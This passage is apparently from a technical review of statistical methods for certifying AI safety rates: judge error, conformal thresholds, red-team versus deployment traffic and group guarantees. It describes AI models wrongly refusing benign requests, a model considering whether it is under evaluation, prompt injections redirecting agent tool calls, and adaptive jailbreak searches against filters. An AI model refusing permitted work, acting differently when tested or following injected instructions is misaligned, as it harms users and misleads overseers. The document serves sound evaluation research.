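The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six models' responses to 400 harmful requests, using twelve prompts with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's measured harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. Rewording a prompt without changing its structure or framing moved the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points. The effect was only 2.1 points for GPT-4.1, and it ranged by topic from zero for harassment to 39.6 points for copyright. Zhang had no human labels, so the results do not show which prompt was most accurate. A team that tries several prompts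 and keeps the one that gives the lowest failure rate could appear to meet a limit without changing the model.

### Errors that coincide

No published study appears to measure how often a judge's errors on harm, refusal and factuality fall on the same response. The nearest evidence suggests that these errors are not independent. All 43 false alarms in *SARSteer* were responses that began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly. The model presumably should have refused the requests in that test, but if the judge made the same error after wrongful refusals, each false alarm would create a false joint failure. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that safety classifiers' errors on harm and refusal labels were positively associated but only partly coupled.

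Research on other tasks points to a common cause. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews evidence that language models often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance. Essay graders call a related problem the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every sub-score. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found a halo when a language model gave all of an essay's sub-scores in one call, and scoring each dimension in a separate call halved it. The study found no credible evidence that the models' halo was larger than that of trained human graders, so human labels may have correlated errors too. Separate calls are a simple precaution for safety labels, but nobody has shown that they make the errors independent.

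Using several judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges also mark wrong answers as correct when they would have given those answers themselves. A whole panel could therefore miss a factual error that many models share.

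### Correcting the rate with human labels

If a team knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. In the first example it recovers the true rate of 0.1%. But if the team estimates specificity at 99.1% instead of 99%, the estimated rate rises to 0.21%, and at 98.9% it falls below zero. Estimating specificity to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 human-labelled good responses. If 2,995 human-labelled responses contained no failures, the team could establish a 0.1% limit without a judge.

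Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into a test of whether the failure rate is below α. They estimate the judge's error rates on a small human-labelled set, calculate the judged failure rate that a true rate of α would produce, and then lower that cut-off to allow for sampling error in both the human-labelled and judge-labelled data. They prove that, if the judge is good enough, this test is more likely to certify a safe model than one that uses only the human labels. One of their main examples uses an α of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels.

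The method is much less useful for rare failures. With a 0.1% limit, 1,000 human-labelled good responses, 100,000 judge labels and the error rates above, even a perfect model would pass only about 5% of the time. The cut-off also relies on a normal approximation, which is rough when the human-labelled set contains only about ten judge errors.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. The judge labels a large set of responses, and people label a separate random sample of m responses that the judge labels too. The estimate is

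θ̂ = judged rate − average of (judge label − human label) over the m responses.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for any sample sizes. The main assumptions are that the human labels are correct and that the sample comes from the same population as the other responses.

The estimate is unbiased but can still be imprecise. Even with unlimited judge labels, its variance in the 0.1% example is about 0.010/m, ten times the 0.001/m from human labels alone, because the judge is wrong ten times as often as the model fails. A refinement called PPI++ weights the judge's labels to minimise the variance, but in this example the best weight reduces it by only about 7% compared with human labels alone. If the true failure rate were 10%, the same judge would reduce the variance by about 80%, equivalent to having five times as many human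 labels. The method therefore suits common failures such as false claims better than rare joint ones.

### Conformal thresholds computed from noisy labels

*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) describes a condition under which a conformal guarantee for judged scores also holds for the true scores. Let q̂ be the threshold computed from the judged scores. Coverage of the true scores is adequate if a true score is at least as likely as a judged score to be at or below q̂. A judge that exaggerates every harm score meets this condition, but one that overlooks severe harm may not.

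*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) proves that conformal prediction keeps its coverage of the true labels under several simplified kinds of noise. It concludes that most practical applications need no correction, although adversarial noise can break the guarantee. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that noise can either raise or lower coverage. Assuming that no correction is needed is a poor default for safety labels, because a judge that systematically misses one kind of failure can make the threshold too low.

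A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct the threshold. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) recovers the threshold that clean labels would have given, if errors depend only on the true label. The refusals in *SARSteer* violate this assumption because the judge's false alarms all fell on one kind of safe response. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) found similar clustering in a judge that checked answers for required elements. Five of 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors.

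### Escalating uncertain cases

A judge can also leave difficult cases unlabelled. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) accepts a judge's verdict only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the case to a stronger model. The method guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people on the cases that it labels. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, the method guaranteed more than 80% while labelling almost 80% of the cases.

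High agreement with people is weak evidence that a judge catches rare failures. If 0.1% of responses fail, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 99.9% of the time and misses every failure. The team would need a separate guarantee of agreement on the responses that truly fail.

Escalating a case to another model helps only if that model is right where the first was wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, paired a fast classifier called Jev with larger language models. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Escalation improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Human reviewers should therefore check uncertain cases and also a random sample of confident passes to catch failures that no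 model flags.

### Extending the corrections to several labels

Published versions of these corrections mostly use one label per response. *SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark for power-seeking by AI models, comes closest to an exception because it applies the Rogan–Gladen correction across several dimensions. It defines specificity on runs with no power-seeking in any dimension, which suits a limit on how often at least one metric fails.

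Prediction-powered inference extends most easily to joint failures. If people label each sampled response on every dimension, the team can combine those labels into one joint label per response and apply the same formula. The sample then reflects any correlation between the judge's errors across dimensions.

The Rogan–Gladen correction also works on a joint label, but the judge's specificity on that label is less stable. In the table above, which assumes independent errors, the judge wrongly reports a joint failure in about 0.12% of the responses that don't have one. That rate rises if the model makes more false claims, even if the judge stays the same, so the team would have to measure it again for each new model.

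The team could apply conformal corrections for noisy classes by treating the eight patterns of passes and failures on three dimensions as eight classes. It would then have to estimate 56 separate error rates. Seven of these must be estimated from responses that truly fail on every dimension, and there may be too few of those.

Escalation has no published joint version. If separate guarantees of 95% agreement on three dimensions applied to the same set of responses, all three labels would be right for at least 85% of them.

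## Why red-team prompts are not exchangeable with deployment traffic

Even with correct labels, every guarantee so far assumes that the calibration cases are exchangeable with future ones. Safety teams often calibrate on red-team prompts because these yield far more failures per label than ordinary traffic. But testers write or select these prompts to provoke failures, so they are not exchangeable with deployment traffic. If they are harder than real prompts, the resulting bound would seem to be too cautious at worst.

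Only step 1 of the rank proof, that every order is equally likely, depends on exchangeability. This assumption can fail in several ways, and the resulting error is not always conservative.

### Prompts chosen because they cause failures

Selection breaks step 1 because testers choose the calibration prompts for their bad responses, and nobody selects the next user's prompt that way. Suppose testers write 20 prompts at a time and keep only the one whose response scores worst. With 99 prompts collected this way and α = 10%, the response to an unselected prompt exceeds the threshold only about 0.5% of the time. The guarantee of at most 10% still holds, but the threshold is much higher than it needs to be.

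Kaur compared two popular red-team benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations that represented ordinary use. On a word-based measure, the average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. A neural measure gave 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as different from each other as from the real queries, so pooling them is a poor way to approximate traffic. Kaur cautions that LMSYS-Chat-1M covers only ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to test this.

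Kaur also states that a clean result on test prompts puts no upper bound on failures in deployment without some assumption linking the two distributions. The model might fail only on a kind of prompt that is almost absent from the test but makes up most of the traffic.

A change of wording alone can cause a large distribution shift. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, a 2026 paper on conformal methods with scarce labels, describes a classifier trained only on plainly worded examples to sort prompts into 14 safety categories. The classifier was 78.5% accurate on plain prompts and 59.1% accurate on adversarial rewrites. A filter calibrated on one style of prompt may therefore make many more errors on the other.

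### When harder prompts make a bound cautious

The argument from difficulty can be made exact for a single score. Suppose the cases are independent and future responses are no more likely than calibration responses to exceed any given cut-off. Coverage is then at least 1−α, because the threshold covers, on average, at least 1−α of responses like those in the calibration set, and it covers future responses at least as often.

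With several harm dimensions, this condition has to hold for each number the team bounds. It can easily hold for harm and fail for wrongful refusal. Suppose adversarial prompts produce harmful content 8% of the time and never a wrongful refusal, while benign prompts produce harmful content 0.05% of the time and a wrongful refusal 4% of the time. Suppose also that adversarial prompts make up 90% of the red-team set but 1% of real traffic. The last row assumes that the two failures never coincide.

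| | Red-team set | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 7.2% | 0.13% |
| Wrongful refusal | 0.4% | 3.96% |
| Either failure | 7.6% | 4.09% |

The red-team set overstates harm about 56-fold and understates wrongful refusal about tenfold. In 1,000 red-team prompts, the team would expect four wrongful refusals. That count gives a p-value of 0.029 against a 1% limit, so the team would certify with 95% confidence that the wrongful refusal rate is below 1%, even though the true rate in traffic is almost 4%.

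A limit on the rate of any failure would hide the problem, because the red-team figure of 7.6% is well above the 4.09% in traffic. A limit on a joint failure that involves refusal would not have that margin. If half of all wrongful refusals also contained a false claim, the two failures would occur together in 0.2% of the red-team set and 1.98% of traffic.

The same imbalance makes strict filters seem to raise the refusal rate less than they would in deployment. A filter that blocks an extra 10% of benign requests adds 1 percentage point to the refusal rate in the red-team set, but 9.9 points in deployment traffic. Calibrating separately on adversarial and benign prompts would remove the part of the error that comes from the difference in mix.

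### Hard prompts and production rates at OpenAI

The best evidence on real products comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They compared two ways to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. One used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real user prompts that had previously caused failures. The other took a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply.

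The table sets GPT-5.4's failure rates on Challenging Prompts beside its later rates in production, for six of the nine categories of disallowed content.

| Category | Challenging Prompts | Production, per 100,000 replies | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
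| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

Harm rates are usually higher on the hard prompts than in production, but by factors that vary too much for a single correction to work. The categories also rank differently. Of the nine, violence has the second-highest rate on the hard prompts but only the fifth-highest in production.

For extremism, neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 failed on any of the hard prompts, while the production rate rose 5.6-fold, from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. With no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound falls below 4.6 per 100,000 only if the set has more than 65,000 prompts. A bound from a smaller set would still have held for the production rate, but it would have been too loose to reveal the increase.

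When a category's rate in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the hard prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 13 cases, about as often as guessing would, while resampled conversations did so in 12 of 13. The resampled conversations were less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, their predictions were more accurate than those from the hard prompts in six of nine categories, but over all 20 tracked behaviours they were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same.

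### Attackers who respond to the threshold

Unlike selected prompts, an attacker's prompts can depend on the threshold that the team deploys. If a filter lets through a harmful response on 0.5% of attack attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then reuse or share the prompt that worked.

Step 1 fails because the new score depends on the calibration scores through the threshold, but the calibration scores don't depend on the new score. With the joint-failure filter, an attacker who keeps searching until a failure gets through produces a score above the threshold every time. The expected loss on such a request is 1 for any α, and a larger calibration set would not lower it.

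Attackers may not need to change the question. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an attack that exploits social conformity in language models and leaves the input to the conformal method unchanged. Reweighting cases by how common their inputs are cannot correct for this, because the inputs are the same and every weight is 1.

Red-teamers can attack the deployed filter itself, which makes the exercise more realistic but reduces the number of independent trials. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 probes, adjusting each to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. A second trial would require starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over. A campaign of 3,000 adaptive probes therefore cannot support the binomial bound that 3,000 independent prompts would.

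### Repeated templates and long conversations

Static prompt sets also contain fewer distinct cases than their size suggests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that HarmBench's 1,212 human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) combine 300 harmful requests with 91 templates. Whether this invalidates step 1 depends on where the new prompt comes from.

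If a new prompt comes from the same shuffled pool as the calibration prompts, the marginal guarantee still holds, but the binomial bound and the Beta law do not, because they require independent cases.

If the new prompt uses a template that the team has never seen, the marginal guarantee fails too. For example, suppose the 99 calibration prompts are 11 variants each of 9 templates, and variants of one template always get the same score. With α = 1%, the threshold is the largest calibration score. If the new template is exchangeable with the other nine, it has a 10% chance of scoring highest and exceeding the threshold. This failure rate is ten times the target, even though the team labelled the 99 cases that the formula requires. Real variants are less alike than this, so the failure rate is usually closer to the target.

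Prompts written by the same person also tend to share features. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) collected 1,364 adversarial conversations, averaging 2.95 adversarial prompts each, from 48 students on one master's course. That makes about 4,000 prompts, or 84 per student. If the outcomes for each student's prompts had a correlation of 0.1, the 4,000 prompts would be equivalent to about 430 independent ones under the survey-statistics correction that Kaur uses. The students also all attacked the same 7-billion-parameter Italian-English model, in two-hour sessions.

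In a long conversation, each reply depends on the ones before it, so a team that calibrates on opening replies cannot treat later ones as draws from the same distribution. For AI agents that act in many steps, *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) treats exchangeability as an assumption about each step and warns that changes of state within an episode can violate it. Treating each whole conversation as one case avoids the problem but leaves fewer cases for calibration.

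### New users and new models

Traffic also changes over time as news events, new features and school terms alter what people ask. Step 1 then fails because the new case always comes last, so a reader who saw the shuffled scores could guess better than chance which one was most recent.

The guarantee does not show whether exchangeability has failed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, notes that correct labels rarely arrive in real time, so a classifier's accuracy can fall from 95% to 80% without anyone noticing for days or weeks. Leong tested an alarm that needs no labels because it compares recent classifier scores with a fixed reference sample. Varied production traffic raised its false alarm rate 5.4-fold unless the alarm was recalibrated on representative traffic. The alarm therefore also needs a representative sample, which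 a red-team set does not provide.

A severe shift can be easier to detect. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calibrated prediction sets on one security dataset, with a target of 90% coverage, and applied them to another. In all 12 tests, 96% to 100% of the sets were empty. An empty set cannot contain the right answer, so coverage was at most 4%. Under exchangeability, at most 10% of the sets could be empty, so counting them can reveal the shift without labels.

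Williams and colleagues found smaller changes between successive ChatGPT releases. They had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's, which isolates the effect of the change in conversations. The largest difference in any failure rate was about 2.5-fold. An error of that size is modest for a forecast, but it would make a true rate of 0.5% look like 1.25%, and labeling more of the old conversations would not reduce it. Rates often varied more within one release than between successive releases, although updates to OpenAI's instructions to the model may partly explain this.

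Replacing the model can raise some failure rates and lower others. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the rate of hateful content in production rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 replies, while sexual content fell from 69.4 to 53.0. A bound calibrated on GPT-5's responses would have been too lax for hateful content and too cautious for sexual content.

A new model may also fail on different prompts even if its developer changes nothing on purpose. Chang and colleagues tested this with 150 models of 1 billion parameters each. They pretrained three models on each of 25 mixtures of training data, varying only the random seed within a mixture, and then safety-trained two copies of each on the same examples in different orders. Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. For each pair of models, the researchers then correlated the rates at which the two failed to refuse each prompt.

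| What differs between the two models | Correlation across prompts | Best template stays the best |
|---|---|---|
| Order of examples in safety training | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |
| Pretraining seed and data | 0.779 | not given |

The single most effective attack seldom carries over to a new pretraining run, but effective attacks as a group can. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that one model most often failed to refuse and tried them on a model from another run with the same data. The second model failed to refuse them only about 7% less often than the first. Larger models might behave differently, and a failure to refuse is not always a harmful answer.

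When testers collect prompts because one model fails on them, the resulting set is hard for that model. The set will probably be somewhat easier for that model's successor, which may also have weak points that the set does not cover. This weakens the argument from difficulty a little further.

Step 1 fails if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, even if the prompts match real traffic. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test.

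### Random samples of logged traffic

A useful guarantee for deployment is still possible. A team can draw a random sample from its recent logs, label the responses users received, and recalibrate before much has changed. These responses come from ordinary use, so they reflect the real model, instructions and mix of users. Random sampling makes them exchangeable with the rest of the log, and if the next week resembles the last one, they are nearly exchangeable with the next week's responses too.

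In the two-group example, a random sample of 10,000 responses would contain about 13 with harmful content and 396 wrongful refusals. The 95% upper bounds would be about 0.21% and 4.3%, each a little above the true rate. With 10,000 red-team prompts instead, the bound on wrongful refusal would be about 0.52%, far below the true rate of 3.96%.

The results at OpenAI support this approach, though they come from the harder task of forecasting a model's behaviour before release. Across 60 behaviour-release pairs, forecasts from resampled conversations correlated at 0.91 with later production rates on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate of how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues trace most large errors to differences between their test environment and the live product.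 A team that labels replies already sent to users avoids that source of error.

Older or borrowed logs are less reliable. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. For an outside auditor without access to private logs, WildChat may still be much better than a red-team set.

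A log can also be unrepresentative of deployment traffic. The OpenAI sample excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who had opted out of data sharing, so its rates describe only the remaining traffic. A log of released responses also omits the ones the current filter blocks, so a team that wants to loosen its filter would need to store and label those too. Heavy users and long conversations supply many similar cases. Taking one response per user brings the sample closer to independence, but the bound then describes a typical user more than a typical response.

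Rare harms remain the main reason to use red-team prompts. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million. A good attack campaign can provide evidence about such failures with much less testing. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark with no failures would need about 4,400 prompts to give equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. However, the campaign tests what the model can be made to do, so a team cannot use its result to bound the failure rate in deployment traffic.

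## Guarantees for groups of prompts instead of the average prompt

Red-team prompts and ordinary traffic differ partly because they contain the same kinds of prompt in different proportions. An overall guarantee depends on those proportions, and it can hold even if the model often fails on one kind of prompt. A team can instead set a separate limit for each kind of prompt, but this takes many more labels.

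### How a low average can hide a bad group

Suppose a group makes up a share p of all cases and has failure rate V. Its failures alone add pV to the overall failure rate. If the overall rate is at most α, then pV ≤ α, so

V ≤ α/p.

This concentration bound cannot be improved without further information, because every failure might fall in that one group. With an overall limit of 1%, the failure rate could be as high as 10% in a group with 10% of cases, and 100% in a group with 1% or less.

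Joint failures can be more concentrated in a small group of prompts than single failures are. In the earlier example, the 10% of prompts that were hard produced 55% of the harmful responses and 55% of the false claims, but 93% of the responses that were both harmful and false. The overall joint rate was about 0.65%, which meets a 1% limit, but the rate on hard prompts was about 6%.

### Separate limits for the parts of a tool call

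*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents. Agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. A call to send an email has separate fields for the recipient, body and attachments. Text from a web page or an incoming message may legitimately influence the body, but it should never determine the recipient. Attackers hide instructions in such text, for example to redirect a payment to a new account.

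The method gives each field a role, such as target (where the action goes), credential, command or content. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's intent and the system lets the change through. Each field's score is its similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's prompt. Conformal risk control then sets a separate threshold for each role, based on that role's risk limit.

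Rahman and colleagues tested the method on recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The runs came from AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks of hidden-instruction attacks. Target fields made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on the overall violation rate permits violations in about 8% of target fields. On InjecAgent with GPT-4o-mini and a 10% overall limit, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, but the attack succeeded on every attacked target field. Calibrating by role reduced target violations to zero.

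A team could protect targets by tightening the overall limit, but this wastes much of the budget. Two sets of tool calls can have the same scores and the same average loss per call, even if every violation is in a target field in one set and in the body of an email in the other. A system that uses only the scores and averages cannot distinguish these sets, so it must keep the overall rate below αp to cover the case where every violation is in a target field. For a 1% limit on targets, the overall limit would be 0.12%.

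Reweighting the average did not solve the problem. Rahman and colleagues tried four losses with a single threshold, including ones that gave more weight to risky or rare roles. Each loss either exceeded the 1% limit on target violations, with rates of up to 21.2%, or left one model completing only 0.4% of its tasks. With a separate threshold for each role, target violations were at most 0.3% and the models completed 9.4% to 14.9% of their tasks.

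Credential fields were too rare to certify separately. The calibration sets contained 0 to 22 of them, so the smallest usable limit averaged 6.7% to 63.6%, depending on the model. Combining all six models gave only about 91 credential fields, while a 1% limit with 95% confidence requires about 300. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. The pooled group was large enough for a 1% limit, but the concentration bound also applies within it. If credentials made up 5% of the pool, up to 20% of them could be violations.

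### Role thresholds under model and attack transfer

Rahman and colleagues also applied the thresholds to eight new combinations of models and attacks, with a 2% limit on target violations. The table shows averages over 20 random splits of the data.

| Thresholds | Conditions within the limit | Worst violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, one fixed threshold | 65.6% | 2.9% |
| Original, one conformal threshold | 57.5% | 5.2% |
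| Original, fixed threshold per role | 100% | 0% |
| Original, conformal threshold per role | 100% | 0% |
| Recalibrated, fixed threshold per role | 89.4% | 2.9% |
| Recalibrated, conformal threshold per role | 97.5% | 0.8% |

With the original thresholds, fixed thresholds did as well as conformal ones, so the gain came entirely from separating the roles. The conformal correction helped in a harder test, where the agents used a set of tools absent from the calibration data. Conformal role thresholds met the limit in all 24 combinations of model and tool set, compared with 19 for fixed role thresholds and 12 for a single conformal threshold.

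Part of this robustness comes from caution, as the method also blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields across the six models. When the system rejected every flagged call, the agents completed 9.9% of their tasks, compared with 35.1% without a defence.

Rahman and colleagues claim a certificate only when new fields are exchangeable with the calibration fields, or after recalibration on labelled data from the new condition. They do not claim one for the transfer results. In one test, the attacker's text no longer appeared word for word in what the agent read, which made the similarity score almost useless. A single threshold from the old data allowed violations in 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating by role reduced the average to 0.04%, but only by blocking or changing 84% of harmless fields.

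The certificates with a stated confidence also assume that fields with the same role are independent. This may be false when one run produces several such fields, so Rahman and colleagues recommend treating each run as one case in those deployments.

### Calibrating by group or by label

In Mondrian conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, the team sorts its calibration responses into non-overlapping groups and computes the usual conformal threshold separately in each. The rank proof then applies within each group, provided the team chose the groups without looking at the calibration scores.

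The true label can also define a group, such as all harmful responses. This label is unavailable when the system has to act, so the system checks each possible label against that label's own threshold. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea with a monitor that predicts whether a car's planned path will cause a collision. The monitor raises an alarm unless it can rule out the label "unsafe".

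About 16% of the 15,321 simulated test frames were unsafe. For one of the two models tested, with a 90% target, the monitor caught 70.9% of unsafe frames when the labels shared a threshold and 89.6% when each label had its own. Using separate thresholds also raised false alarms from 15.4% to 51.8% of safe frames. The calibration data did not include the test scenarios, so exchangeability may not have held.

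Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) use the same principle in *Conf-Guard*, which ends a conversation when a running score suggests a jailbreak. They calibrate only on malicious conversations, so a 95% target limits the expected success rate of attacks to 5%. They point out that this is much stronger than a 95% guarantee over all conversations. If 1% of conversations were attacks, the overall guarantee would hold even if every attack succeeded.

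A guardrail can keep missed attacks within a limit and still block many benign queries. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* therefore searches for the system prompt that lets through the most benign queries while keeping the missed-attack rate within its limit.

A team could limit the share of joint failures that its filter releases. If 2% of responses are joint failures and the filter releases at most 10% of them, at most 0.2% of requests end in a released joint failure. If joint failures become more common, the 10% limit stays valid but the 0.2% rises proportionally. The team could use red-team prompts to collect joint failures for calibration, but the guarantee carries over to deployment only if these failures get scores similar to those of failures in ordinary use.

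### Why a change in the mix is harmless

Suppose every group's failure rate V_g is at most α. If the groups' shares of future traffic are q₁, …, q_G, the overall failure rate is

q₁V₁ + … + q_GV_G ≤ α(q₁ + … + q_G) = α.

The limit therefore holds for any mix of these groups, even if the team doesn't know the mix in advance. In the two-group traffic example, separate limits for adversarial and benign prompts would stay valid whether 90% or 1% of prompts were adversarial. If the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, the future mix also must not depend on which calibration set the team drew.

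The argument requires each group's failure rate to stay the same. If a "medical questions" group contains both routine questions and emergencies, a rise in the share of emergencies would change its failure rate. The argument also does not cover groups that were absent from calibration.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of group guarantees in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They let small language models decline multiple-choice questions, with a 10% limit on errors among the questions answered. When the mix of easy and hard questions changed, the error rate with a single threshold for all questions exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

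The method arranges the groups in a tree, from all questions at the top to narrow groups at the bottom, and calibrates a threshold for each. It divides the confidence error δ equally among the groups so that all the limits hold at the same time. Each question is first tried in its narrowest certified group, then in a broader one if the model is not confident enough to answer.

On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the method had no violations in 500 trials for two of the three models. However, the share of questions answered fell from 84.9% with one threshold to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B, and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Salem and colleagues excluded groups with fewer than 30 calibration examples, but larger groups can still fail to qualify. With five groups and δ = 5%, each group has a confidence error of 1%, so even with no errors it needs at least 44 answered questions to certify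 a 10% limit.

### The impossibility of a guarantee for each prompt

Shrinking the groups until each prompt has its own guarantee does not work. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain why in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, where they restate a theorem from Vovk (2012) and from Lei and Wasserman (2014) about predicting a numerical outcome. If a method guarantees coverage of at least 1−α at almost every input x, for every possible distribution, then its prediction set has infinite expected length at almost every x that has zero probability by itself.

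This is because data on other prompts cannot rule out any score at x. Suppose we pick any score y and change the distribution so that responses to prompts in a tiny region around x always score y. If the region is small enough, the calibration set will almost never contain a prompt from it, so the method will return the same prediction set as before. The guarantee must also hold for the changed distribution, so that set must contain y with probability at least 1−α. The same argument works for every y, so the set must contain each possible score at least that often, which makes it useless.

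Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker goal: coverage of at least 1−α in every group that makes up at least a share p of cases, however the group is defined. By the concentration bound, a method with overall miscoverage of at most αp achieves this. Their main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better. If no single input has positive probability, the expected length of the prediction set is at least the smallest value, over all c between 0 and 1, of

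(1−α)/(1−cα) × L(1−cαp).

Here L(1−a) is the shortest expected length for overall coverage of 1−a when the distribution is known. At c = 1 the expression is L(1−αp), the length for the stricter overall target. Smaller values of c correspond to sometimes returning an empty set at random, which is no more useful. To get 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases, a team would in effect need 99.5% coverage overall.

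Text prompts do not strictly meet the theorem's condition, because a prompt is a finite string and can have positive probability. But most long prompts are so rare that a new one will almost never appear in the calibration set, so the practical difficulty is similar. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes that other researchers have proved similar results for estimating an outcome's average at a given input. When the outcome is a failure label of 0 or 1, that average is the prompt's own failure probability.

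A team can still bound the failure rate on one chosen prompt by sampling many responses to it and counting the failures, but the bound applies only to that prompt.

### Thresholds that depend on chosen features

Guarantees are still possible for a modest number of groups chosen in advance. These groups often overlap, since a prompt can be a medical question written in Spanish. Mondrian calibration would need a separate group for each combination of topic and language. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a method that doesn't need these separate groups.

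They start from the fact that a guarantee for each prompt is equivalent to a guarantee under every reweighting of the prompts. They then require coverage only for reweightings from a chosen class.

1. The team chooses features of a prompt, such as a 1 if it is medical and a 0 if not. The class consists of all weighted sums of these features.

2. For each possible score s of the new response, the method fits a threshold to all n+1 scores, including s. The threshold is also a weighted sum of the features, and the method fits it by quantile regression, which aims to put a fraction 1−α of scores below it.

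3. The prediction set contains s if s is no higher than the fitted threshold for the new prompt.

At the best fit, the weighted share of scores at or below the threshold is at least 1−α under every non-negative reweighting in the class. The fit treats the new response like the others, so by exchangeability the same guarantee holds for the new response in expectation. Coverage is therefore at least 1−α in every chosen group, even if the groups overlap. For continuous scores and independent cases, coverage in a group exceeds 1−α by at most G/((n+1)p), where G is the number of groups, n is the number of calibration cases, and p is the group's share of prompts. With 20 groups, 9,999 calibration cases and a group that makes up 5% of prompts, the excess is at most 4 percentage points.

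This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. It covers the medical group and the Spanish group, but it does not cover Spanish medical questions separately unless the team adds them as another group.

Ye, Pan and Li (2026) apply the method to factual accuracy in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*. A model generates several answers to a question, and a second model scores them. The aim is to return a set that contains at least one correct answer, using a threshold that depends on the question's estimated difficulty.

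| Simulated data, 90% target | Overall coverage | Coverage in the worst of ten groups | Average answers returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 90.2% | 57.4% | 16.7 |
| Threshold fitted to difficulty, no conformal correction | 90.2% | 84.3% | 15.7 |
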